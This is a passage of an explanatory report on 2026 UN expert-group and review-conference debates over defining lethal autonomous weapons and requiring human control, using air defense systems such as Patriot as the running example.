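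On 4 September 2026 the chair said for the record that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose or primary function. The United Nations transcript of the meeting shows that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. Patriot's defensive role would therefore not exempt it, and keeping it in semi-automatic mode might not either, because it would still be capable of firing automatically. The chair distinguished between a class of targets, from which the system selects, and a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. Raid-level approval could fall into the second category, which is treated more permissively.

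Delegates discussed air defense that week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation, arguing that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the proposal required only that people be able to apply a judgment whenever the law requires one, not that they have constant direct control. Israel wanted the text to allow for judgment exercised beforehand, through a system's design, its limits and the decision to activate it.

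Norway also asked for a limit on the number of engagements before someone has to authorize more. For an air defense system, that could mean stopping after eight shots until an officer renews permission. The limit would reduce the damage from a battery firing at false tracks, but it might also stop a battery partway through defending against a real raid of 20 missiles. The December draft had included such limits, along with limits on target types, duration and area.

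The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships, a limit that the draft report had dropped. The proposal would permit automatic fire at missiles, but it would not prevent most of the accidents that matter here, because a crew or computer that mistakes an airliner for a missile would treat it as a permitted target.

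These drafts also concentrate on the law of armed conflict, which applies once fighting has begun. It is less clear what the drafts would require in a crisis before the first shot, when restrictions on automatic fire would be most useful. Pakistan and Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to international law more broadly, while Israel wanted it to refer only to the law of armed conflict.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Russia welcomed it but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. In November the treaty's parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. They chose that word because some countries had objected to "negotiate",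 according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni, expects the work to separate weapons the law forbids from those states may use under regulation. Air defenses would almost certainly be regulated rather than forbidden, since the states that would have to agree already depend on them.
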